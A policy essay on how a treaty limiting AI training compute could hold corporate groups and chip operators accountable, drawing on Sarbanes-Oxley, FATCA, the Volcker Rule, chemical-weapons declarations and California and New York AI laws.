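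Enforcement of section 302, the certification rule in Sarbanes-Oxley, has been modest. Carter Ledyard & Milburn (2020), a New York law firm, noted that the Act made chief executives and finance chiefs personally take part in gathering material information. But until then, the SEC had brought section 302 cases only where there was an underlying fraud or another significant problem. Certification therefore added a charge to cases that investigators were already bringing, and there is little sign that it helped them find the misconduct.

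### One officer for a group of banks

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) comes closer to what a treaty would need, because the people who sign its certifications answer for foreign companies supervised by those companies' own governments. Congress passed it in 2010 to find money that Americans kept in accounts abroad. A foreign bank has to identify its American customers and report their accounts to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Otherwise, anyone paying it certain kinds of American income, such as dividends, must withhold 30 percent as tax.

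A banking group could have avoided this duty by signing up one bank and moving its American customers to another. Congress therefore applied the duty to the whole "expanded affiliated group", broadly a common parent and the companies below it in a chain of more than 50 percent ownership. Under the Treasury's regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), no bank in such a group could take part unless every other financial institution in it also took part or qualified for an exemption, so one member that stayed out could expose all the others to the 30 percent tax.

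The strict version was hard to keep because bank secrecy laws in some countries made reporting a crime. A group with even one branch in such a country could not comply. The regulations gave members in those countries a temporary "limited" status, which ended after 2016. The United States also negotiated intergovernmental agreements, now with more than 100 jurisdictions. Under these agreements, a bank keeps its status when local law prevents a related bank from complying, as long as the related bank identifies itself as a non-participant, reports what its local law allows, does not seek American customers who live elsewhere, and is not used to get around the rules.

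Under the more common type of agreement, Model 1, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the IRS. Most of those banks do not have to certify compliance to the IRS.

Where a certification is still due, one person can sign for several banks. The process works as follows:

1. One institution in the group, the "compliance FI", agrees to run a single compliance programme for any members that elect to join it.
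2. It names a responsible officer with enough authority to run the programme.
3. The officer reviews the programme and each member's compliance over a certification period, normally three years.
4. The officer completes the certification on the IRS's website and ticks the name of every member it covers.

On the IRS's *Periodic Certification* form for these groups, the officer confirms that the programme exists and that the review took place, then answers yes or no to a list of specific failures. The list includes whether any member deliberately or systematically failed to report American accounts, and whether any member has set money aside in its accounts for a future tax bill arising from its own non-compliance. The second question is clever because a bank that expects such a bill has often told its accountants. An AI form could require the officer to say whether any company in the group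 had made a financial provision for breaking the training limit.

An officer who knows of an unrepaired failure can file a "qualified" certification that describes the failure and gives a plan to fix it. An officer who cannot certify can say so and give a reason. Section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley has no qualified form, so an officer must either sign or refuse. For training compute, a qualified form would probably produce earlier and more honest reports, as long as filing one did not excuse the training run itself.

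A flaw in FATCA's model is that the officer's certification covers only the group members that choose to join, while the others must comply separately. An AI law would have to include every member in the certification.

The IRS has also had to decide which company's officer should sign for a group. Some funds have a "sponsor", another firm that oversees their compliance, and the proposed rule required the responsible officer to be an officer of that sponsor. IRS (2019) records a commenter's request to allow an officer of another company in the sponsor's group, because that company was sometimes the one responsible for compliance. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS T.D.: FATCA Verification and Certification Requirements* (2019) reported that the IRS adopted the final rules, which also cover consolidated programmes, with limited changes from its proposal. AI developers would raise the commenter's point if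 their safety or legal staff worked for a service company that trained no models.

In 2018 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million on FATCA and was still not ready to enforce it. About half of the account reports lacked a valid American taxpayer number. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported in 2019 that missing and inaccurate taxpayer numbers made it hard to match the banks' data to tax returns. By 2022 the inspector general put spending at $574 million and enforcement revenue at $14 million.

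Those figures leave out any tax that people paid because they feared discovery, and they are better evidence of how the IRS used its data than of whether officers told the truth. They are still a warning for a treaty, since a government could collect a group certification from every developer and have nobody able to check it against other information. An AI treaty would have the advantage of fewer companies to check, perhaps a few dozen developers compared with hundreds of thousands of registered financial institutions.

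### The Volcker attestation

The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, bars banks from short-term trading for their own profit and from most investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. It applies to every "banking entity", a term that includes an insured bank, any company that controls one, and nearly all the affiliates and subsidiaries of either. A bank therefore generally can't avoid the ban by moving a trading desk into a sister company.

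Under the version of that ban that regulators adopted in 2019, the chief executive of a banking group with at least $20 billion in trading assets and liabilities must attest to regulators each year that the bank has processes to establish, maintain, enforce, review, test and modify a compliance programme reasonably designed to achieve compliance. A foreign bank may instead have the US-based senior manager of its American operations attest for all of those operations.

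The Volcker Rule attestation covers the compliance programme, so a chief executive can sign it in good faith while a trader in London breaks the rule. That makes it fairer to the signer, but much weaker than a promise that nothing forbidden took place. Regulators can punish a weak programme directly. In April 2017 the Federal Reserve fined Deutsche Bank $19.7 million for failings in its Volcker compliance programme.

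For AI, applying the training ban to the whole group before adding a certification matters more than the attestation's wording. If the ban binds every company in the group, B commits an offence by training, regardless of who signs the certification. The certification then gives a senior executive a personal reason to prevent it. If the law covered the group only in the certification, B's training run would be lawful, and A's chief executive would be punished for describing it wrongly.

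### Signatures from below

A chief executive cannot personally inspect several hundred companies, so corporate groups use the sub-certifications described earlier. The head of each subsidiary or division usually collects similar statements from the managers below before signing one to the parent. Staff at the parent follow up any exceptions, often through a disclosure committee of the kind the SEC recommended in 2002. The chief executive then relies on all these statements when signing the public certification. At an AI developer, the engineers who schedule jobs on each cluster would sign the first statements.

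The chain fails when a lower signer lies. A chief executive who relied on the lie in good faith has committed no crime under a rule like section 906. The lie may not be a crime in itself either, because the lower signer told it only to the parent, though it may be evidence of fraud.

The case of HealthSouth, an Alabama hospital company, shows how well a claim of ignorance can protect the person at the top. In 2003 prosecutors charged its former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, with false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley, the first such case against a chief executive. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over a fraud of about $2.7 billion, and some of them testified that he had directed it. Scrushy's defence was that his subordinates had deceived him, and the jury acquitted him in June 2005. Four years later a state judge, applying the lower civil standard of proof, found against him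 in a shareholders' suit and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

Two changes would strengthen the chain for AI training. The law could require lower signers to send their certifications to the government as well as the parent, with their own penalties, which would keep the narrow view's best feature. It could also take money from the top signer without proof of guilt, as section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already does for financial accounts. If misconduct forces an issuer to restate its accounts, its chief executive and finance chief must repay a year's bonuses and profits from selling the company's shares. The text does not require the misconduct to be theirs. Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts chain CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million in 2011, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud.

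An executive who would lose a year's bonus and profits on shares if B trained in secret would have a strong reason to check B's sub-certification against its electricity bills. The penalty would have to be large, because a successful frontier model could be worth far more to its developer than one executive's pay.

### What a group-wide certification would say

No treaty or AI law contains wording of this kind. A version that borrowed from all three American laws might read like this in plain words:

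"I am the chief executive of the ultimate parent. I certify that:

1. The first list names every company that belonged to the group at any time this year, with its country, its owners and the person in charge of its computing.
2. The second list gives the total training compute of every model that a company in the group worked on and that has received more than 10^25 operations. The totals include rented chips, earlier years and work by other companies.
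3. No model on the second list passed 10^26 operations without approval. No company in the group approved, financed or guaranteed such a run by anyone else.
4. The third list names every outside company that sent us unpublished model weights for further training, or received them from us, and the compute behind each model at the time.
5. The head of each company on the first list has signed these statements for that company, and copies are attached. Where I could not inspect a company's records, I have named it, given the reason and stated how many chips it uses.
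6. In the past 90 days, people outside the training teams have checked these lists against chip records and cloud bills. I have reported every error and breach that they found."

The list of members matters most to a prosecutor. Under a general phrase such as "A and its affiliates", A's lawyers could argue at trial that D was never an affiliate. A list forces A to take a position each year that it can later be held to. If A leaves out B, a prosecutor can prove the statement false from a share register, without having to understand machine learning. Choosing the tests for who belongs on the list is a separate and difficult problem.

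If the certification includes companies that left the group during the year, it covers the spin-off E, but only for the year in which E leaves. The third list would show that E took model weights with it. In later years the group certification no longer covers E, unless the law extends the duty to the founder.

If A, B and C each contribute 0.4 × 10^26 operations to a model, and compute is added up by model rather than by company, the second list has to show that model at 1.2 × 10^26. The statement that no model passed the limit is then false. If the three companies are unrelated, the last one to work on the weights would have to get the earlier figures from whoever sent them, or refuse the work.

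Nobody has yet agreed on rules for what the sum should include. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who argue that a compute threshold is a bad trigger, ask, for instance, whether compute spent generating artificial training data should count, and whether work repeated after a crash should count twice. Suppose B pre-trains a model with 0.65 × 10^26 operations and repeats another 0.10 × 10^26 after a failure. C spends 0.15 × 10^26 generating training data, and A spends 0.15 × 10^26 on later reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the limit, but excluding either the repeated work or C's data would put the group under it. A treaty would have to settle these questions in an annex and revise it as methods changed. Until then, an honest signer could get the sum wrong.

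Dividing the stages of training among companies has also become more attractive. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that training after the first stage took 10 to 20 percent of a model's compute in 2025, and that many observers expected the share to rise. A group could put that work in a separate company without technical difficulty.

The signer has to come from the top of the corporate structure, which is unusual at some developers. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a law class, pointed out that a nonprofit now controls OpenAI's for-profit company, and that voting trustees may elect a majority of Anthropic's board, subject to a failsafe that investors can trigger. He called these arrangements untested. A certification by the chief executive of OpenAI's operating company would not cover another company that the nonprofit might set up beside it. The nonprofit's signer might know little about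 training, so the sensible answer is to require both signatures.

### Cost and over-reach

Most of the cost of group certification comes from the controls that support the signature. The SEC estimated in 2002 that its new certification would add five hours to the work on each foreign issuer's annual report. It predicted that the section 404 assessment of internal controls would cost about $91,000 a company, but a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million among 217 mostly large companies.

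A developer's compute controls might cost a similar amount. That would be about 3 percent of the chip rental for one run at the limit, but a heavy burden for a university laboratory. Since the Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds in 2024, the total cost would be small compared with that of Sarbanes-Oxley, which applied to thousands of issuers. Drafters could lower it further by exempting groups that use few chips. A subsidiary that neither owns nor rents AI chips could be listed in a single line.

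Over-reach is the more serious objection, and the narrow view is right that a signer cannot see everything. The wording above therefore lets the chief executive name companies whose records are closed, as the SEC staff let management do. FATCA shows why some exception is needed, because one bank's home law could put a whole group in breach. It also shows how to limit an exception, since the non-participating bank must identify itself and may not act as a channel for the others. An AI law could leave C out of the certification provided no company in the group sent it chips, weights or staff for large training runs. If C needed those things from A, A would have the bargaining power to demand C's records.

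The partner that owns the other half of C might object that A is disclosing a shared business to A's government. Foreign secrecy and data laws could also prevent A from disclosing some of the information. But a count of chips and operations reveals less than a bank's customer list. The two owners could also agree in the joint venture contract which of them would report. Otherwise both should list C, since a regulator can easily remove a duplicate.

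Group certification need not make criminals of honest executives over what happens in distant subsidiaries, as critics may fear. A rule modeled on section 906 would not criminally punish a signer who did not know the certification was false. That signer could still lose pay, if the law provided for it, and the company would face a fine.

A company left off the list is a harder problem for the group view. If A's staff train through a shell company that rents chips from F, the certification is false and the crime is serious, but every document behind it comes from the people hiding the run. Staff who check the lists against A's own chip records and cloud bills will find nothing, because the evidence is at F, in the records of a data centre that A does not own.

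## The case for declaring chips and data centres instead of companies

The hardware view starts from records like those in F's data centre. Under this view, whoever operates a large set of AI chips must declare where the chips are and what they are used for, whether the operator is A, a subsidiary of A or an unrelated company.

A developer can register a new company much more easily than it can acquire the chips for a large training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000, so the 32,000 chips needed for a three-month run at the limit would cost about $1 billion. A developer can move a run from company A to company B by signing a contract, but the run still needs the same chips in a building with enough electricity.

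### What operators would declare

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their paper includes a draft treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the limit in the example of companies A to F.

Under the draft, each member state sends an international body a register of every cluster (a set of chips that can work together) with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the network links between them. States update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction. Companies may keep ownership of their chips, but the owner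 of a small cluster might have to move it into a monitored data centre and use it remotely.

The draft defines a cluster without regard to ownership. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or are networked to work on the same job. Seven separately owned sites could therefore be one cluster.

A register of locations does not show what the chips are doing. The framework that Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025, in a working paper for the research institute RAND, covers both. Organisations that own or use thousands of high-end chips would declare their clusters and the work done on them, including the model weights, training code and data. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

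| What inspectors establish | How a developer might cheat | A possible check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The declared work really took place | Declares a scientific simulation but trains a model | Re-run random parts of the declared work on trusted chips and compare the results |
| The declared work obeys the rules | Declares a run openly and hopes nobody notices that it lacked approval | Test the declared models, data and code |
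| Declared clusters did no other large-scale work | Trains on chips that it says are serving customers | Compare the chips' power use and network traffic with the declared work |
| Nobody has left out a large cluster | Keeps chips in an unlisted building | Follow chips from the factory, and question staff |

A developer needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as strong as the weakest of them.

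Scher and Thiergart suggested simpler tools for governments to combine with these declarations. Inspectors could count a random sample of the chips at each declared site and install cameras to show whether any leave. Operators could also account for their chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) until too few were unaccounted for to allow a prohibited run. Another option is to slow the network links between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that they are still fast enough to serve answers to customers but too slow for training across groups. Inspectors would not need to see any code for this.

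### The size of a run at the limit

The number of chips depends on the length of the run, the speed of each chip and its utilisation, the share of that speed a real job achieves. An H100 can carry out roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Assume 40 percent utilisation and a run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10^26 ÷ (7.8 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 32,000 chips

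If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the run draws about 45 megawatts. The 1.4-kilowatt figure is also an assumption. Scher and Thiergart estimated about 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kilowatts each, which would lower the total to about 38 megawatts.

A developer can make each site smaller by taking longer or by using more sites:

| Length of run | Chips in total | Power in total | Each of 7 sites | Each of 20 sites |
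| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW | 4,600 chips, 6.4 MW | 1,600 chips, 2.3 MW |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 23 MW | 2,300 chips, 3.2 MW | 800 chips, 1.1 MW |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 11 MW | 1,100 chips, 1.6 MW | 400 chips, 0.6 MW |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 5.6 MW | 570 chips, 0.8 MW | 200 chips, 0.3 MW |

The table leaves out the time that sites lose exchanging updates when a run is split between them. If that raised the compute needed by 30 percent, a figure Scher and Thiergart used as an illustration, the 90-day run would need about 42,000 chips. Slow runs also have a commercial disadvantage. Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. After a two-year run, a developer might own a model that a rival could train with a ninth of the compute.

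The chip count could also be much lower than 32,000. Scher and colleagues assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. They also assumed 50 percent utilisation, which they called "realistic but optimistic". On these assumptions, each chip does two and a half times as much work, and 13,000 chips drawing 18 megawatts could finish in 90 days. Their draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so developers could not use the faster format to stay under the limit.

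These figures help set the size at which a cluster must be declared. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 chips would take two years to reach their limit of 10^24. A treaty with a limit of 10^26 could allow the same two years by setting the threshold at 1,600 chips, but twenty sites of that size could together complete the run in 90 days or less. The threshold therefore has to be lower, or the law has to count linked sites together. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which covered clusters from about 100,000 H100s, would have missed every arrangement in the table.

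### Finding undeclared sites

Scher and colleagues rated eleven ways of finding chip clusters of different sizes. They judged satellite images and electricity monitoring very useful to foreign inspectors looking for clusters of 10,000 chips or more. At 1,000 chips, they judged that satellites might help but would be unreliable, and that electricity monitoring would no longer work. At 16 chips, they rated four methods very useful: compulsory reporting by owners, records of chip sales, monitoring of the black market, and whistleblower programmes. The raters favour a treaty, and no one has tested their judgements on hidden clusters.

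A 45-megawatt site would be conspicuous, but Scher and Thiergart thought a state could fairly easily hide a 6-megawatt one, which uses about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. They cited an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, most of them with no AI chips. It is harder for a company to hide a site from its own government than for a state to hide one from other countries, because the company needs an electricity supplier, building permits and staff whom it cannot stop from talking to the police.

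For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips to looking for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so a government or treaty body could record each chip at the factory and follow it through every sale. Chips sold before the treaty would be harder to track. Scher and colleagues thought smugglers had probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for three 90-day training runs at once.

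Baker and colleagues described chips that would slow down or stop unless a regulator regularly renewed their licence, even at sites nobody had found. This would need secure hardware that doesn't yet exist, and they estimated that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. They also warned that a government could abuse the power to switch off another country's chips. Until such chips are common, finding undeclared sites depends mostly on sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers.

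### Chemical plants and the people who sign for them

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already uses declarations by site. Besides banning chemical weapons, it covers industrial chemicals that could be used to make them, listed in three schedules. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and manufacturers now use in bulk to make plastics.

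The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification rules, reproduced by acts.co.za, require a declaration of a Schedule 3 plant site to give the site's name, the owner or company operating it, its address and the number of declared plants there. The company is one entry on a form about a place, so a new owner changes the entry and the site still has to be declared.

Governments file the declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A handbook by the OPCW (2008), which administers the convention, lists plant sites separately from national totals. The United States collects the information through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), which require companies to report to the Commerce Department and admit international inspectors.

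Someone has to sign for each site. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Who submits declarations, reports, and advance notifications*, the facility's owner, operator or senior management official is responsible for its filings. Instructions from the U.S. Department of Commerce require one of these people to sign a Certification Form stating that the information is accurate and complete. The form also names a contact for questions, who need not have signed it or prepared the declaration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) still lists the form in its handbook. Under the general federal law on false statements, a signer who knowingly lied could face up to five years in prison.

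This arrangement meets the narrow view's requirement that signers know what they are signing for, because a plant's operator can inspect the plant. It also avoids any argument about whether the plant belongs to a larger group. Its weakness is the word "or" in the list of signers, which lets a company choose a site manager to sign even if headquarters decided to break the rules.

Two details of the chemical declaration rules would be useful in an AI law. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, trading companies, which may import or export chemicals without owning a plant, also have to file a Certification Form if they have something to report. A firm that resells computing time without owning chips could have the same duty. According to a federal filing copied on omb.report, a Schedule 2 site must declare if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three years, and it enters a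 zero if it has since fallen below the threshold. Under a similar rule, a cluster could not avoid declaration by shrinking for a year.

### The Kalaye Electric Company

Site declarations miss any site that its operator does not declare. Iran tested centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel or weapons) at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, which it described as a watch factory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, asked to see the site in 2003.

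The IAEA (2003) reported in June that Iran admitted making centrifuge parts at Kalaye but denied using nuclear material there. Iran did not have to declare a workshop that only made parts, so the inspectors had to appeal to its promise of transparency. Iran Watch's *Kalaye Electric* recounts that Iran allowed limited access in March and full access in May, but no environmental sampling, which can detect tiny particles of uranium. CBS News reported that Iran turned away inspectors who came to take samples. The IAEA (2003) reported in August that it had asked again in July.

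Iran finally allowed the sampling in August, after removing equipment and moving internal walls. The samples still contained particles of high and low enriched uranium that did not match the material Iran had declared, as the IAEA told Iranian officials in September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*, Iran admitted in a letter of 21 October that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye from 1998 to 2002.

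Inspectors had learned nothing useful from the company's name and stated business, and found out the truth by entering the building and testing it. But AI training leaves no trace comparable to the particles uranium leaves behind. Once a developer had removed its chips, inspectors would find a room with heavy wiring and strong cooling, and would have to rely on records held by electricity suppliers, chip sellers and network firms.

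Inspectors would also need to get access sooner. Five months passed between the first visit to Kalaye and the sampling, and a 90-day training run would have been over by then. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure, the challenge inspection, under which a state must let inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. No member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well it would work against a state that resisted.

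### Company F and the divided run

Site declarations handle F much better than any certification by A would. F would have to declare its cluster and report that one customer had used 32,000 chips for 90 days, or about 69 million chip-hours. The customer, a shell company, would have to declare what it had trained. If it declared nothing, inspectors would see a very large block of unexplained chip-hours, and they could stop the run without knowing who was behind the shell company.

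Inspectors would still have to decide whether F was to blame. Baker and colleagues suggested judging a cloud firm by whether it reports suspicious customers. A firm that does so promptly is probably innocent, while one that stays silent about an obvious violation is probably involved. The rule also gives F a reason to vet large customers before accepting them.

Declarations cover B, C, D and E in the same way as F, but only if their chips are in member states. Scher and colleagues' draft would therefore deny AI chips to countries outside the treaty, but this would not affect chips those countries already had.

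The divided run, in which three companies each put 0.4 × 10^26 operations into one model, is harder to detect. All three clusters would appear on the register, but the companies would declare three separate runs, each below the limit. The evidence that the runs belong together is in the weights. If the companies train the model in relay, the second company's starting weights are the first company's final weights, and inspectors who can compare them will see that they match.

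A developer could disguise the link by altering the weights slightly before passing them on, or by claiming that the second run started from random weights. Inspectors could test that claim by repeating the first part of the declared run. If the real run began with a partly trained model, the results would not match.

If the three companies train at the same time on linked sites, Scher and colleagues' draft would count those sites as one cluster. Baker and colleagues count chips as a cluster only if a single entity controls them, which would bring back the argument about who controls what. The difference matters most for small sites. Under Baker and colleagues' definition, twenty shell companies with 1,600 chips each could claim that none had a cluster large enough to declare, and inspectors would have to prove that one person controlled all twenty.

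Lowering the thresholds would help only a little. Baker and colleagues recognised that small violations on declared and undeclared chips could add up to a large one, and suggested halving the thresholds as a buffer. Halving a threshold of 10^26 would still let through three shares of 0.4 × 10^26. An even lower threshold would catch those, but a developer could split the training among more partners.

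### Scattered chips, tenants and trade secrets

Chips will become easier to hide as they improve, because the same training run will need less power. Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a run that needs 45 megawatts today would need about 11 in three years. They also warned that if people learned to pool gaming computers for training, a government might have to monitor equipment in private homes. Baker and colleagues limited their framework to thousands of chips partly to avoid such intrusion.

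A developer could also hide prohibited training in a large, lawful cluster. Baker and colleagues expected methods based on power readings to have significant margins of error. If inspectors can account for a developer's computing only to within 10 percent, a developer with 320,000 chips could run 32,000 of them for 90 days, enough to reach the limit, without the discrepancy standing out. The leading developers, which the treaty is mainly meant to restrain, are best placed to exploit this margin of error.

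The owner of the chips may not know what its customers are doing with them. A cloud firm can see how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much electricity and network traffic they use. It usually cannot read the customer's code or data, and many customers choose a cloud firm for that reason. Scher and Thiergart thought it would be hard to identify training from power use alone if a state was trying to disguise it, though temporary access to the code would help. A customer could also rent from twenty firms under twenty names. Each firm would supply about 3.5 million chip-hours, worth some $7 million at $2 an hour, and see only a twentieth of the run. Regulators would have to combine the firms' declarations to find the whole run.

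Developers' strongest objection is likely to be confidentiality. A declaration of use would contain the weights, code and data that make a developer valuable, and a spy at the inspecting body could steal them all at once. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership much less sensitive, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. For the sensitive material, they proposed a cluster guarded by both sides, where inspectors can run tests but take out only short answers such as "pass" or "fail". They also discussed Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips that is meant to let several parties run an agreed program on data without seeing each other's. Its security record is poor, and by Intel's count researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions and the security hardware they rely on.

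An early treaty would probably have to be limited to information on locations, customers and chip-hours. That would be enough to find the run at F, but not to show that three companies had passed one model between them, because inspectors could not compare the weights.

### Why someone should still sign

An officer's signed certification can cover facts that inspectors cannot measure. A power meter cannot show whether a model's starting weights came from another company, but the person who ran the training knows. For a cluster of 320,000 chips, an executive can state that the unexplained 10 percent of its use was not a hidden run, and can be prosecuted if a whistleblower later proves otherwise.

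Each training run on rented chips should have two signers, one from the site's operator and one from the customer. The operator's signer would certify the number of chips, who the customers were and how many hours each customer used. The customer's signer would certify what the customer had trained, the total compute behind the model, where its starting weights came from and who had paid. The operator's signer would then answer only for the operator's records and would commit no crime if the customer lied.

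The customer's signer might be a nominee who knows nothing, as with the shell company. To prevent this, the law could bar a cloud firm from supplying more than a million chip-hours, about 1.4 percent of a run at the limit, until the person directing the work had signed. The nominee could still lie about being that person, but F would have a name, a signature and a record of payments to give investigators, and F's managers would risk prosecution if they knew the name was false.

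Site declarations would also make a group certification easier to check. If A's chief executive certified that the group had used 20,000 chips, but operators' declarations showed that companies on A's own list were using 52,000, a prosecutor could add up the declarations to show that the certification was wrong. Proving that the chief executive knew it was wrong would take further evidence, such as the internal statements from the people who ran each cluster.

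## How existing AI laws and bills treat affiliates

Any law aimed at large AI developers has to define the developer, so legislators have already had to decide whose conduct a developer answers for. The laws and bills described here do not limit training compute, and most of them require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A treaty's drafters would probably still start from their wording, and most of the American laws and bills mention affiliates.

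### The certification in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, came closer than any other bill to an officer certification for AI. Both houses passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, so it would have applied to a run just over the treaty limit, which costs about $140 million in the earlier example.

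The early drafts exposed developers to criminal charges. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the version of 20 March required a developer to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. The developer had to certify that decision under penalty of perjury, which in California carries two to four years in prison. A developer that could not rule out the danger had to adopt safeguards and have its chief technology officer or someone more senior sign a yearly certification of compliance.

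LegiScan (2024), a bill-tracking service, lists twelve versions of SB 1047. In mid-August 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments that replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones. Opponents had claimed that the perjury clause could send start-up founders to prison, although a false statement is perjury only if the person making it knows it is false.

The final version still required the chief technology officer, or a more senior officer, to sign a yearly statement of compliance to the state Attorney General. The statement had to describe how the signer had checked compliance, including the documents reviewed, the tests performed and the contact details of any outsiders relied on. That requirement is worth copying because a prosecutor who has to prove what the signer knew could start with the signer's own list of documents reviewed.

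The final version also required the signature much later. The March version required the first certification before training. The final version required the first statement within 30 days after the developer released the model or began using it for something other than training and testing, and yearly statements only while the model was in commercial or public use. For a treaty that limits training, the March timing is better.

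The final bill had no specific penalty for the signer. The Attorney General could sue the developer for up to 10 percent of the market price of the training compute, or up to 30 percent for a later violation. For the $140 million run, those maximums would be about $14 million and $42 million. But the penalties applied only if the violation had caused harm or theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety, which a false statement alone would rarely have done.

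### Disregarding the corporate structure

SB 1047 also had a rule for developers that use their corporate structure to avoid paying. A court had to disregard the separation between affiliated companies, and make each of them liable for the full amount, if it found that both of these were true:

- In developing their corporate structure, the affiliated companies took steps "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
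- As a result of those steps, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or an injunction.

The Judiciary Committee's summary of the March version lists the same two conditions but does not link them. The final version required the state to show that the deliberate steps caused the problem.

This clause went further than the ordinary law in *Bestfoods*, under which a court can pierce the corporate veil if an owner has misused the corporate form. SB 1047 would have required the court to do so once it found both conditions. The first condition would still have been hard to prove against Company A, which could say that it set up B years ago for tax reasons. The second would not have been met if B had enough money to pay its own fine. The bill did not define "affiliated entities", so A's lawyers could have argued about whether C and D qualified.

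The clause would also not have changed who had to certify compliance. SB 1047 placed its duties on the developer, meaning the person that performed the initial training, so B's officer would have signed for a model that B trained. A might have had to pay for B's violation, but A's chief technology officer would not have had to make a statement about B.

### Affiliates' revenue in California and New York

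A year after the veto, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, largely to match California's law. The legislature did so in March 2026, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

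Both laws apply to a "frontier developer", a person that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which "together with its affiliates" had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

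The two laws define an affiliate in the same words. In California's text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a person is an affiliate of another if one controls the other, or a third controls both, "directly or indirectly". Neither law defines control.

The duties fall only on the company that trained the model, not on its affiliates. Suppose A has revenue of $2 billion a year and its affiliate B, which has none, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A's revenue counts towards the threshold, so B is a large frontier developer and must publish the plan and file the reports. If A has trained no such model itself, it owes nothing under either law, even though B has the heavier duties only because of A's revenue. If both have trained such models, each must cover its own. A large business would probably publish one plan for all its companies, but neither law requires it to.

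The rule closes a gap that many developers could have used, since a research laboratory inside a large business often has little income of its own. It also covers E, the spin-off, because New York's definition of a person includes an individual. A founder who controls both A and E therefore makes them affiliates, and A's revenue counts toward E's.

But affiliates count only toward revenue, and neither definition combines their training compute. If affiliates A, B and C each put 0.4 × 10^26 operations into one model, then on a plain reading none of them is a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. Adding the words "together with its affiliates" to the compute threshold would fix this for companies in one group.

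### False statements without a signer

Neither law requires an officer to sign anything. Both forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and forbid large developers to make such statements about their compliance with their own plans. New York exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but careless false statement can therefore break the law, whereas section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley punishes only signers who know the report is wrong.

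The penalties are modest and apply to the company. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives New York's maximums as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version Hochul signed. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's Attorney General can seek these penalties only from large developers, so a smaller developer that lies breaks the law but does not face these fines.

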